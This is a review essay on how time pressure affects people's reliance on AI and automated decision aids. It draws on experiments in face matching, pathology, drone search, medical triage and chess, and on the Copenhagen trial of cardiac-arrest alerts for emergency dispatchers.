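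Whether a model's advice changes a decision depends on the person's starting estimate as well as the weight they give the advice. If an ambulance centre sends a crew when the call-taker's final estimate is at least 50%, a call-taker who starts at 48% and gives the model's estimate of 80% a weight of only 0.1 ends at 51.2% and sends one. A call-taker who starts at 10% and gives the same advice a weight of 0.5 ends at 45% and does not.

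The best weight depends on how accurate the two estimates are. If their errors are independent and neither estimate is consistently too high or too low, it is

best weight = p² / (p² + m²)

where p is the typical size of the person's error and m that of the model's. When both are 10 points, the best weight is 0.5. If haste raises the person's typical error to 15 points and leaves the model's at 10, the best weight becomes 0.69. A hurried person who leans harder on the model may therefore be responding sensibly. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, cite research in which people typically moved only about 30% of the way towards advice, and a study of general practitioners who moved about 54% of the way towards an AI system's estimate of cancer risk.

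People may also move towards a number merely because they saw it, even if it is irrelevant, which psychologists call anchoring. Experimenters cannot distinguish anchoring from sensible use of good advice by the weight of advice alone, since both move the final estimate towards the advice. They can distinguish the two by giving advice that carries no information, or by working out the best weight and checking whether people exceed it.

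### Judging a face from a glimpse

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 American adults to decide whether two photographs showed the same person, much as a passport officer does. Each participant judged 78 pairs of faces, a third shown for 2 seconds, a third for 5 and a third for 10. Once the faces had disappeared, participants answered "same" or "different" and marked the answer as a guess, probable or definite. They then saw a simulated facial recognition system's answer and gave a final answer. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right on 92.3% of pairs. It was wrong on two pairs at each viewing time.

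The aid raised average accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%. The unaided figures in this table follow from averages that Hua and colleagues report.

| Viewing time | Accuracy before seeing the aid | Accuracy after | Pairs on which participants switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% |

Participants gained most from the aid, and switched their answers most often, when they had seen the faces for only 2 seconds. Hua and colleagues point out that hurried participants had more wrong first answers to correct, so they disagreed with the aid more often. If participants' errors were independent of the aid's, they would have disagreed with it on about 39% of pairs at 2 seconds and 35% at 10 seconds, and switched in about 45% and 42% of those disagreements, respectively. This rough estimate suggests that hurried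 participants switched more mainly because they disagreed with the aid more often, and only slightly because they were more willing to switch when they disagreed.

Under-reliance did more harm than over-reliance. Across the experiment, participants switched to a right answer 1,513 times and to a wrong one 138 times, but they still finished with about 2,100 wrong answers. The aid was wrong on only 774 trials, so more than 1,300 of those mistakes must have come on trials where it had shown them the right answer. If they had always copied the aid, they would have been right 92.3% of the time. Their confidence did not justify overruling it, since even the first answers they marked as definite were right only 73.9% of the time.

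They were also poor at choosing when to switch. Participants whose first answer was wrong accepted correct advice about half the time. On pairs that the aid got wrong, participants' accuracy fell by 31% of its starting level after 10 seconds of viewing the faces, by 45% after 5 seconds and by 44% after 2 seconds. Haste may therefore increase over-reliance, but the difference was not statistically significant. Each person saw only two such pairs at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. An earlier version with easier faces showed the same general pattern, also without significant results, perhaps because participants did so well unaided that the aid could help little.

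The experiment limited how long people could look at the faces but not how long they could take to answer. It therefore shows how people use advice after a brief look, which may differ from how they use it when they must answer at once. People also couldn't look at the faces again after seeing the aid's answer, whereas a passport officer can look back at the traveller after an unexpected result.

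### Estimating tumour cells against a countdown

In the study by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. They first did this alone and then, two weeks later, with each image and a working AI model's estimate on the screen together. In each round, half the images came with a 10-second countdown. Laboratories use such estimates to decide whether a sample holds enough tumour DNA for a genetic test, and the researchers counted an answer as correct if it fell on the right side of a 25% threshold. The model was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

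The model's help reduced the experts' average error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But in 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert crossed the threshold to agree with the model, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and abandoning a correct answer for a wrong one in 38.

Those 38 cases are the 7% rate of automation bias that Rosbach and colleagues report. The rate is a share of all 560 assisted estimates, including those in which the model was right and those in which the expert was wrong from the start. Experts who were right at first and then saw wrong advice must therefore have followed it more than 7% of the time.

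There were 19 of these reversals with the countdown and 19 without it. The resulting errors were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 points from the true value instead of 19.4. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that hurried experts relied more on the model to reduce mental effort, so bad advice moved their estimates further from the true value. That may be right, but the errors varied widely within each group of 19. If the cases are treated as independent, the 8.4-point difference has a standard error of about 6, so it could easily be due to chance.

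The evidence that experts moved further towards the model is stronger. A version of the weight of advice, adjusted to lie between 0 and 1, rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant change. Whether this was a mistake depends on how good the model was compared with the experts. If the model's typical error was as large as the experts' unhurried error and independent of it, the formula for the best weight gives a rise of the same size, from 0.50 to 0.56.

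Rosbach and colleagues interpret the shift toward the model's estimates as anchoring, but their design makes that hard to establish because no group repeated the task without the model. An expert who estimates 24% one day may well estimate 27% two weeks later, crossing the threshold without having seen the model's estimate. An expert's second estimate will also tend to move toward that of a reasonably good model, because both track the true percentage. Some of the apparent shift, and some of the 38 reversals, may therefore be ordinary variation between one look and the next.

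### Drones, hidden letters and hotel reviews

*Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009) describes a simulated drone mission in which participants looked for targets with the help of an aid that was reliable for some and unreliable for others. Time pressure made participants depend more on the aid, which improved their overall performance when the aid was reliable and worsened it when the aid was unreliable, as in the radar operator's table.

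The earlier drone research also found that people relied too little on an aid when they had plenty of time. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) reports that unhurried operators tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than it would have done alone, while hurried operators followed it and matched or beat it. Tunstall and Rice's own experiment varied how hard the targets were to find. Time pressure helped less when the targets were easy, presumably because people who can find the target themselves have less to gain from following the aid.

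In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey had people search for target letters in a simulated medical image, alone or with a highly reliable aid. Time pressure made people worse at the search when they worked alone but not when they had the aid. They also inspected less of the image when hurried and when aided, and Rieger and Manzey infer that they followed the aid without checking it thoroughly. Hua and colleagues cite the study as evidence that time pressure increases reliance, while Rosbach and colleagues cite it as evidence that time pressure reduces reliance. The study's own summary favours Hua and colleagues' reading. Hua and colleagues also cite a separate luggage-screening study, Rieger and Manzey (2020), as evidence that time pressure increases reliance.

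Less searching is weak evidence that time pressure increased reliance on the aid, because people with less time search less whether or not they have an aid. Stronger evidence would be that time pressure reduced searching more when people had the aid than when they did not. The team did worse than the aid alone under both levels of time pressure, so people did not always follow the aid.

Haduong and Smith asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from a model. Unaided people do little better than chance on this task. The model was right 86% of the time in testing, but the researchers picked reviews so that its advice was wrong on exactly half, making it no better than guessing. Participants earned a 50-cent bonus for each correct answer. In one condition they also lost 80 cents for each wrong answer, and in another they had to answer within 30 seconds to earn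 the bonus. Some participants saw only the advice, while others also saw the words that had influenced the model or a written explanation from ChatGPT, which could produce one for either verdict.

Among people who saw explanations, the time limit increased both under-reliance and over-reliance, making them less likely to accept right advice and more likely to accept wrong advice. The effect was clearest with written explanations. One participant told Haduong and Smith that they simply followed the AI system whenever there was a timer. The threat of losing money instead made people take 40% longer over their first answer, but their accuracy hardly changed.

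### What might explain the differences

Differences in the aids' accuracy explain much of the apparent conflict over whether haste is harmful. Extra reliance hurt with the unreliable drone aid but helped with the reliable one, and it probably helped with the face-matching aid, which was right in most disagreements. In the pathology study, the model was right in only 29 of the 67 cases where experts crossed the threshold to agree with it. More switching of that kind would probably have done harm, even though the model's advice improved the average estimate.

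Sánchez suggests that how well people choose when to switch depends on how easily they can check the output. Accuracy doesn't explain why they choose so poorly. A radiologist can quickly inspect a spot the system has marked on a mammogram, but checking a written diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. No study in the review tested this directly. If Sánchez is right, the time available matters because it determines which checks are possible. The operator of the overheating pump in the earlier example had 30 seconds left after receiving the model's advice. If a second gauge on the same desk takes 10 seconds to read, the operator can find out whether the advice is sound. If the only check is to walk to the pump, the operator can only guess how far to trust the model, and more effort won't help.

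Experience reduces reliance on a model, which can help or hurt. In the pathology study, each step up a four-step scale of experience was associated with a 0.06 drop in the adjusted weight of advice, and in the mammogram study, more experienced radiologists were better at resisting wrong suggestions. But experienced people who trust an accurate model less will also reject more good advice. Training in the use of AI has not been proven to solve the problem either. Sánchez describes a trial in which all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, and those who received erroneous suggestions still reasoned less accurately. Because the trial had no untrained group, it can't show whether the course reduced the harm.

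The experiments also put people under time pressure in different ways. *Time pressure and reward value's influence on visual search performance and behavior* distinguishes between telling people to hurry, giving everyone the same time limit, and setting each person's limit from their own untimed speed. Only the last accounts for how fast each person works. Hua and colleagues shortened the time for gathering evidence, while Haduong and Smith threatened the loss of a small bonus. Participants in the hotel experiment took 20 seconds on average when they had 30, so they did worse partly because they rushed more than they had to. A reminder of the time remaining might help workers who rush like this more than a better model would.

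Researchers also mean different things by "using" an aid, and a person who consults a system often may still reject its recommendations. Boussemart (2009), in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, found that people planning military strikes called on the automation more often under time pressure but did not significantly change their problem-solving strategy.

Laboratory findings may not carry over to emergency work, where people can choose when to use the system. *Between compliance and complexity* (2026) found that emergency medical dispatchers used their decision support system less when events were more complex. It notes that services buy such systems largely to help with complex events. A laboratory task usually gets harder because the picture is blurred or disappears sooner, which impairs the person's performance but not the aid's. A complex emergency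 may involve facts that the system does not have, such as a blocked road or a second caller with a conflicting story, and dispatchers may then be right to set it aside. It is impossible to tell whether the dispatchers relied on the system too little without knowing whether their choices or the system's turned out better.

### Relative advantage

*Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaborative Decision-Making in Emergencies* (2026) proposes "Relative Advantage Theory" to explain how people decide with AI in emergencies, and offers initial evidence for its core assumptions. The name suggests that people lean towards whichever they think has the advantage in the case at hand, themselves or the machine, though the full theory may be more refined.

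Several of the results fit the idea that people rely more on a model when they trust their own judgment less compared with the model's. Under time pressure, people became worse at matching faces while the aid stayed as accurate as before, and they switched to its answers more often. Experienced pathologists, who had more reason to trust themselves, relied less on the model. Tunstall and Rice found that time pressure helped less when targets were easy for people to find. The results for the dispatchers also fit if the dispatchers believed they were better than the system at complex events.

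The idea fits the evidence less well if "advantage" means actual advantage. In the face-matching experiment, participants were right 65.3% of the time and knew that the aid was right 92.3% of the time, yet they rejected about half of its corrections. Time pressure made people depend more on the drone aid even when it was unreliable and the extra dependence lowered performance. In the hotel experiment, the advice was no better than chance, but some participants relied on it to save time. People may follow a model because it is quick, without believing that it is more accurate.

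If "advantage" means what people believe, the idea fits almost any of these results, because the experiments did not record those beliefs case by case. A proper test would ask people before each case how accurate they expect themselves and the model to be, and check whether their answers predict when they follow the model. The face-matching task would suit this test because participants already know the aid's accuracy. Showing participants their own scores should make them accept the aid's corrections more often if they reject them because they overrate themselves, but should make little difference if they are merely reluctant to give up an answer they have committed to.

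## When to show the advice, and in what form

How well people use a model's advice depends on how accurate it is and how much they trust it. Neither is easy to change during an emergency, but designers can choose beforehand when the advice appears and what it contains. In model-first order, the person sees the model's output before judging the case. In human-first order, the person commits to an answer, then sees the output and may revise. With advice on request, the output stays hidden until the person asks for it.

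The content of the advice also varies. An attention cue marks something as important without recommending anything, while an action cue recommends a particular step. When the man rings about his collapsed wife, an attention cue might highlight the sound of her breathing on the call-taker's screen, and an action cue might read "start chest compressions". Either can come with an explanation, such as the long gaps between her breaths, or a confidence figure, such as an 80% chance of cardiac arrest.

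### What judging first costs

In human-first order, the person makes a judgement before seeing the model's advice. This protects their judgement from the model's influence, but the main objection is that it takes time. Suppose a call-taker needs 25 seconds to judge a call, 5 to read the advice and 15 to reconcile the two if they conflict. The total of up to 45 seconds fits within a 60-second limit but not a 20-second one.

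| Form of advice | What the call-taker has to do | With 60 seconds | With 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-first | Judge, read, reconcile | Finishes in 45 | Time runs out before the advice appears |
| Model-first | Read, then judge with the advice in view | Finishes in 30 | 15 seconds remain for a partial check |
| On request | Notice a doubt, ask, read, reconcile | Finishes in about 45 | Helps only if the call-taker asks almost at once |
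| Attention cue | Read, then judge what it marks | Finishes in 30 or less | Fits only if the cue cuts judging to 15 seconds |
| Action cue | Read, then obey or refuse | Takes 5 if obeyed | 15 seconds remain for a partial check |

Having the call-taker judge the call before seeing the AI's advice is especially awkward when the time limit is 30 seconds. That is just long enough to judge the call and read the advice, which leaves no time to resolve a disagreement. The ambulance centre would need to decide beforehand which answer to use when the two differ.

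Human-first order isn't always so much slower. When the call-taker's judgment matches the model's estimate, the call-taker has nothing to reconcile and the decision takes 30 seconds. The call-taker can also judge the call while the model is running, so a slow model narrows the gap. If the model takes 20 seconds to produce its estimate, and the call-taker then spends 5 seconds reading it and 15 checking it, model-first order takes 40 seconds, only 5 fewer than human-first order. With an instant model, it takes 20 seconds, which is 25 fewer.

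### Advice before or after a first look

*Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020) reports two laboratory experiments in which people had 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect X-ray images of luggage. Some worked alone, and others had either a highly reliable aid or a less reliable one. In the first experiment, the aid's advice came before the inspection, and people did worse with the shorter limit whether or not they had an aid. In the second, the advice came after the inspection, and only the people who worked alone did worse with the shorter limit.

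This is evidence for human-first order, but it has gaps. The two orders were tested in separate experiments, so another difference between them may have contributed. The time limits applied only to inspecting the X-rays, whereas in an emergency people also need time to read the advice and reconcile it with their own judgment. In both experiments, the person and the aid together mostly did worse than the aid alone, so protection from haste did not ensure good performance. Time pressure also never improved the result, unlike in the earlier drone research that *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes.

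*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) reports a related experiment in which the aid's advice always came first. 45 novices had 5 or 10 seconds to search each bag through a small window that they moved with a mouse. The aid was right about 85% of the time, with eight false alarms and one miss in every 60 bags. People did worse with it than without it. The researchers attribute this to the aid's moderate reliability, and note that an aid may not help people who can already do as well without it.

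Even a short delay before showing advice might help people keep their own first impression. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), 17 people watched the view from a simulated drone and decided whether each object on the ground was a target. They had 2.5 seconds per object, and a coloured marker showed an AI assistant's verdict. When the verdict was wrong, people were right 50.2% of the time with a fast assistant and 61.1% with a slower one. Baker and colleagues describe the response to the fast assistant as "blind compliance", but people who followed every wrong verdict would have judged all of these objects incorrectly.

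The slower assistant was also more accurate, so the experiment can't separate the effects of delay and accuracy. If people noticed the better accuracy, they should have trusted the slower assistant more and resisted its mistakes less, which would mean delay helped more than the figures suggest. Baker and colleagues also combined the individual answers into simulated teams of eight. When the assistant's verdicts were wrong, these teams reached 74% accuracy with the fast assistant and 100% with the slow one. A cue that reaches everyone at once can lead them all into the same mistake, which a team vote can't correct. The exact figures deserve little weight because they come from recombining the answers of the same 17 people, who never worked together.

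A person who judges first may also make better use of facts that the model lacks. In *Does AI Crowd Out Context?*, radiologists evaluated chest X-rays with or without AI predictions and the patient's clinical history. Without the predictions, the history helped most in the cases where it was most valuable. With them, this pattern reversed. If the same happens in an ambulance centre, a call-taker who sees "cardiac arrest unlikely" may give too little weight to the husband's remark that his wife had chest pain all morning. This is a reason to have the call-taker consider such facts before seeing the prediction, though the radiologists were not working against a deadline.

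### Fourteen seconds for two points

Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, measured the benefits and drawbacks of having people make a decision before seeing the AI's advice. Participants used a set of rules to match medicines to the symptoms of imaginary sick aliens. The best medicine scored 1, a second-best one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The AI's advice averaged 0.70. In the larger of two experiments, 316 people worked either without a countdown or with a 60-second countdown for each alien, which they could overrun.

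| Advice | Score, no clock | Seconds, no clock | Score, clock | Seconds, clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 86 | 0.51 | 44 |
| Model-first | 0.77 | 76 | 0.74 | 41 |
| Human-first | 0.79 | 79 | 0.76 | 55 |

Without the clock, the order hardly mattered. With it, the human-first order took 14 seconds longer per alien and scored 2 points higher out of 100, a difference that could easily be chance. If the 2 points are real and a wrong answer loses 100 units, as in the earlier example about waiting, the extra 14 seconds are worthwhile only if each second of delay loses less than about 0.14 units. Both rates in that example, 0.2 and 1, are higher, so the delay would lose more than the better score gains.

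Human-first order did reduce over-reliance. When the model's advice was wrong or second-best, people under time pressure gave the same answer as the model 59% of the time if they saw the advice first and 44% of the time if they saw it second. The score improved so little partly because only about 40% of the advice was faulty, so the 15-point drop affected about 6 aliens in 100. People who reject faulty advice must also find a better answer, and those working alone under time pressure scored only 0.51.

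The smaller experiment, with 159 people, switched the clock on and off every five minutes. Human-first order again took longer under the clock, at 56 seconds against 39. But the clock did not significantly increase over-reliance on model-first advice, perhaps because people who had worked against it kept hurrying after it was turned off. A dispatcher who has just handled a burst of urgent calls might also rush the next one, even with plenty of time.

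Whether advice should come before or after a person's own answer may depend on the person. Swaroop and colleagues split participants by how often they copied faulty advice. Those who copied it less beat both the model alone and people working alone. This held under time pressure when the researchers sorted people by the first half of the session and scored them on the second. Among people who received a random mix of orders under time pressure, the frequent copiers scored 55% on hard puzzles when the advice came first and 70% when they answered first. The others did about equally well either way and were faster when the advice came first. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that a service could use practice sessions to identify which staff need to answer first.

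### Haste favours whichever answer came first

Showing the model's suggestion only after people have given their own answer can fail because they have too little time to reconsider. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separated the time for forming a first answer from the time for weighing the model's suggestion. Participants solved spatial problems and estimated counts. They generally kept their first answers, but were more likely to follow the model when they had longer to weigh its suggestion. The effect of having more or less time to form a first answer depended on the task.

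Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, compare this with a model-first experiment in which people moved further away from wrong predictions when they had more time. In both experiments, people short of time seem to have anchored on whichever answer came first, the model's or their own. Human-first order may therefore replace over-reliance on the model with under-reliance. Under-reliance is the worse problem when the model is much more accurate than the person, as it was for the hurried radar operator in the earlier example.

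Mastrianni and colleagues tested this kind of advice on 35 trauma specialists from six American health systems. Each specialist listened to spoken reports of 12 injured children, based on real cases, and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Each report lasted about 90 seconds, and the specialists had another 30 seconds to decide. In some cases they had no support, in others a display gathered the findings as they came in, and in the rest the display also gave a recommendation once the report had ended. The recommendations were right three quarters of the time.

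The specialists often decided before the advice arrived. They gave about half of their first answers before hearing the results of the physical examination, and in a third of the decisions due to receive a recommendation, they finished the case before the recommendation appeared. Those still working rarely changed their minds. When they had given a wrong answer and then saw a correct recommendation, they switched in 15 of 66 cases. Wrong recommendations did little damage, leading specialists to abandon a right answer in 2 of 31 cases.

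The display with recommendations raised the odds of a correct decision by a factor of 1.80 compared with no support (95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). The display alone raised them by a factor of 1.26, which could be chance. But the recommendations probably did not produce most of the gain. About 56% of decisions were right without support and about 65% with recommendations, yet only 16 of 408 decisions (4%) changed from wrong to right after a recommendation appeared. Answers that specialists settled before seeing the recommendation were right 64% of the time, compared with 55% for answers settled at the same stage with the display alone. Whether the recommendation was right or wrong made no detectable difference to the accuracy of decisions.

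Earlier recommendations would reach more people before they decided, but the model would have less information to base them on. A better compromise might be to ask the person first for less than a full judgement. With 20 seconds available, the call-taker could take 5 seconds to record one fact that the model lacks, such as the colour of the wife's lips, and 5 to read an estimate that takes it into account, leaving 10 for a check. None of these experiments tested such a short first step, and it would work only with a model that can update its estimate almost immediately.

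### When to open access to a language model

A person using a chatbot decides what to ask, and usually has minutes or hours to work with. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to act as city councillors. A company had contaminated the town's water and offered to deal with the contamination if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had 10 or 30 minutes to read seven documents and write an essay justifying their decision. A GPT-4o chatbot was available in the first third of the time, throughout, in the last third, or not at all.

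Essays earned points for making valid arguments, referring to the documents and judging their trustworthiness, and lost points for faults such as fabrication and repetition.

| Access to the chatbot | Average score, 10 minutes | Average score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 |

When people had 10 minutes, those who had the chatbot from the start did significantly better than those who got it late. In the late group, 38% reported using it little or not at all, and people added an average of only 0.68 arguments while they had access. With 30 minutes, people who started alone scored higher, though no single difference between the 30-minute groups was statistically significant. Still, there is strong evidence that the effect of access timing depended on how much time people had.

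Late access had one clear benefit when people had enough time. After 30 minutes, people who had worked alone and then consulted the chatbot wrote less one-sided essays than people who never had it, and made about as many arguments. Some had argued only against the company's offer until the chatbot gave them points in its favour. But Zhi and colleagues scored the reasoning in the essays, not whether the decision was right. The early group's advantage at 10 minutes may partly reflect arguments that the chatbot supplied. Those arguments would matter less in an emergency where the person only has to choose an action.

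People with access throughout were in effect getting advice on request, and under the short limit they did about as well as those who had it only at the start. Time pressure can also change what people ask for. In *Offloading Score* (Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), 40 freelance developers built web applications in either one hour or four, using AI tools of their choice. The researchers estimated how many steps each person would have needed without the tools, then scored the share of those steps the tools saved. Someone who took 11 steps instead of an estimated 20 would score 0.45. The average score was 0.451 under the one-hour limit and 0.308 under the four-hour limit.

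The developers with less time also reused more of the tools' output directly and went back and forth with the tools less. That may be sensible when the output is good, but people who handed over more of the work generally understood their finished program less well, apart from some who used the tools to learn. An analyst who lets an AI agent write a fix during a cyberattack could similarly struggle to understand the fix if it fails an hour later and needs repair.

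### "Look here" or "do this"

An action cue takes the least effort to use when it appears, but can leave the person less prepared for the next decision. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues had about 300 chess players from 55 countries play full games. In some games, an AI tool showed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only marked such moments as critical, and in the rest it gave no help.

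Action cues, which showed players what to play, improved the immediate move, but players made more mistakes and took longer once they were on their own again. Attention cues, which flagged critical moments, improved the immediate move by less but also improved the moves that followed. Overall, both kinds of cue were better than no help. For experts, attention cues gave more than 70% of the benefit of action cues. Novices gained less from attention cues, since knowing that a moment is critical is of limited use to a player who can't find the right move.

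Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues point out in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* that the best action for a strong model depends on equally strong actions following it. Suppose a chess move would win 90% of the time if the model played the rest of the game, but only 50% of the time if the human player did, because the player doesn't understand the plan behind it. If a simpler move would win 65% of the time with that player, the model should recommend the simpler move.

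The choice of cue therefore depends on what happens next as well as on the time available. Poulidis and colleagues give the example of a warning that tells a pilot to change course at once to avoid a collision. The pilot has no time to weigh alternatives and can complete the manoeuvre without knowing how the danger arose. But a call-taker who reads "start chest compressions" must then coach a frightened husband until the ambulance arrives, and notice if his wife starts to move. An action cue would save time at the start of that call, but the call-taker would still need either to understand the case or to keep getting guidance from the system.

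People also need to feel able to refuse an action cue. Some of the physicians Mastrianni and colleagues interviewed worried about the legal consequences of going against a recommendation that would stay in the patient's record. One trainee surgeon in their experiment feared that it would be harder to contradict an AI system in a real emergency without knowing how accurate it was. Having a few seconds to check an action cue is of little use if staff believe that refusing it would put them at risk.

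### Explanations and confidence figures

An explanation is worth showing under a deadline only if reading and checking it takes less time than checking the case without it. If the call-taker has 20 seconds and sees the model's advice first, 15 seconds remain after reading it. With the explanation "eight-second gaps between breaths", the call-taker knows what to listen for, and listening takes about ten seconds. Reading a paragraph on the model's reasoning could take all 15. In the hotel-review experiment described earlier, people who saw explanations used the advice worse under a time limit. Swaroop and colleagues used a much shorter explanation, a single intermediate symptom that participants could check against the rules. Everyone who received advice also received the explanation, so its separate effect is unknown.

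Forced reflection, another way to make people examine advice, usually means delaying the advice or requiring a provisional answer first. Mastrianni and colleagues cite studies in which this made people less likely to accept recommendations, whether right or wrong. It is therefore most useful when the model is often wrong and there is time to spare. When the model is accurate and the deadline is short, forced reflection takes up time and leads people to reject good advice.

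A confidence figure is quick to read, but the person still has to turn it into a decision. Mastrianni and colleagues surveyed 19 physicians, and 15 wanted to see the probability that a patient needed the treatment. Some of those they interviewed found such figures hard to use, and one asked of a "medium risk" label, "is it recommended, or is it not?" An ambulance centre can settle that question in advance by setting the probability above which call-takers should start compressions. If failing to treat a cardiac arrest is four times as harmful as giving compressions to someone who doesn't need them, that threshold is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, and the call-taker should start compressions whether the estimate is 30% or 80%.

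The figure still matters when the call-taker has information that was not in the model's input. Suppose the husband says that his wife has just squeezed his hand. That sign would lower an estimate of 80% to the 20% threshold only if it were 16 times as common in patients who are not in cardiac arrest as in those who are. For an estimate of 30%, about 1.7 times as common would be enough. Nobody can work that out during a call, but the screen could show "start compressions" for both estimates and add "borderline" to the lower one, so that the call-taker knows when weak contrary evidence is enough to change the advice.

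## Alerts for rare emergencies

Alerts appear only when a model's estimate passes a threshold. They suit rare emergencies because nobody has to read an estimate on every call to catch the one call in a hundred that involves one. But when an emergency is rare, even an accurate model can raise mostly false alarms.

The best-documented example comes from Copenhagen, where a model estimated the probability of cardiac arrest every second during emergency calls. If the estimate passed a threshold, a warning could appear on the dispatcher's main screen. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) report the model's performance on 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 were for cardiac arrests, in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*.

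Sensitivity is the share of real emergencies that trigger an alert, and it was 85.0%. Specificity is the share of all other cases that correctly trigger none, and it was 97.4%. The base rate, which is how common the event is among all the cases examined, was 0.66%, or about one call in 152. Together these three figures determine the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that turn out to be true. They give roughly these counts:

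| | Cardiac arrest | Something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 944 | 4,366 | 5,310 |
| No alert | 166 | 163,573 | 163,739 |
| All calls | 1,110 | 167,939 | 169,049 |

Only 944 of the 5,310 alerts, or 17.8%, were true. The model wrongly flagged just 2.6% of the calls that were not arrests, but there were 151 of those calls for every arrest. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the positive predictive value would change greatly with the base rate:

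| Base rate | True alerts per 10,000 calls | False alerts per 10,000 calls | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8.5 | 260 | 3% |
| 0.66% | 56 | 258 | 18% |
| 5% | 425 | 247 | 63% |
| 20% | 1,700 | 208 | 89% |

An ambulance centre could therefore make alerts more reliable by running the model only on calls about unconscious people, among whom arrests are more common. The gain would probably be smaller than the table suggests, because these calls sound the most like an arrest and the model's specificity would be lower on them.

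The centre could also raise the threshold. If this cut sensitivity to 70% and raised specificity to 99.5%, about 48% of alerts would be true, but the model would miss 333 arrests instead of 166. The lost alerts might also be the ones dispatchers need most. A call that barely passes the current threshold probably contains few clear signs of an arrest, so a dispatcher may well miss the arrest too.

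### Why a dispatcher might ignore an alert

The Copenhagen dispatchers recognised 77.5% of arrests, fewer than the model did. But when they suspected an arrest, they were right 55.8% of the time, about three times as often as the model's alerts were. So a dispatcher who disagrees with an alert isn't necessarily making a mistake.

If a dispatcher knew only that an alert had appeared, the odds would be 4.6 to 1 that it was false. Acting on it would still be worthwhile if missing a cardiac arrest did more than 4.6 times as much harm as sending a full emergency response to someone who didn't need it, which seems likely. But the dispatcher has also heard the call. If the patient is complaining loudly of pain in the background, and this is 50 times as common in false alerts as in true ones, the probability of an arrest falls from 17.8% to 0.4%, and the dispatcher can reasonably ignore the alert.

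An alert is harder to judge when the dispatcher doesn't know what caused it. The Copenhagen system gave no explanations, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out. Dispatchers could not tell whether the model had detected a sign they had missed or misread one they had understood.

After many false alarms, people may start to dismiss alerts without considering them, which is known as alert fatigue. At Copenhagen's rates, a dispatcher who took 60 calls a shift would see about two alerts a shift, and a true one about every three shifts. Most true alerts would concern cardiac arrests the dispatcher would have recognised anyway. The trial's figures suggest that about 50 shifts would pass between alerts that revealed an arrest the dispatcher would otherwise have missed, so the dispatcher would have very little experience of alerts being useful.

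### The Copenhagen trial

Blomberg and colleagues tested the alerts in a randomised trial from September 2018 to December 2019. Whenever the model flagged an eligible call, the system randomly showed the warning to the dispatcher or hid it. Dispatchers could ignore a warning, but if they heeded it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle at once. The trial randomised 5,242 calls. After excluding false alerts and other calls, such as those in which someone had already started resuscitation, the researchers analysed 654 cardiac arrests.

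| | Alerts shown | Alerts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests that dispatchers recognised | 296 of 318 (93.1%) | 304 of 336 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Calls in which dispatchers gave resuscitation instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. On average, the model flagged an arrest about 20 seconds before dispatchers recognised it, but showing them the warning did not make them any faster.

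Blomberg and colleagues chose the trial's size to detect a gain of ten percentage points in recognition, but dispatchers who saw no alerts already recognised 90.5% of arrests, so the largest possible gain was 9.5 points. They had based the ten-point figure on the model's lead over dispatchers in an earlier study, *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest* (Blomberg, Folke and colleagues, 2019). In that study, the model recognised 84.1% of all arrests in recorded calls from 2014, while dispatchers had recognised 72.5%.

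The alerts may still have had a smaller benefit. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7. If the observed gain of 2.6 points was real, the alerts prevented more than a quarter of the misses.

Dispatchers did so well without alerts partly because the trial included only calls that the model had flagged. This excluded the 15% of arrests that the model missed, so its perfect score in this sample was built into the design and can't be compared fairly with the dispatchers' 90.5%. Every dispatcher also worked with the system, so the trial can't show whether seeing no alert made them less alert to the arrests that the model missed.

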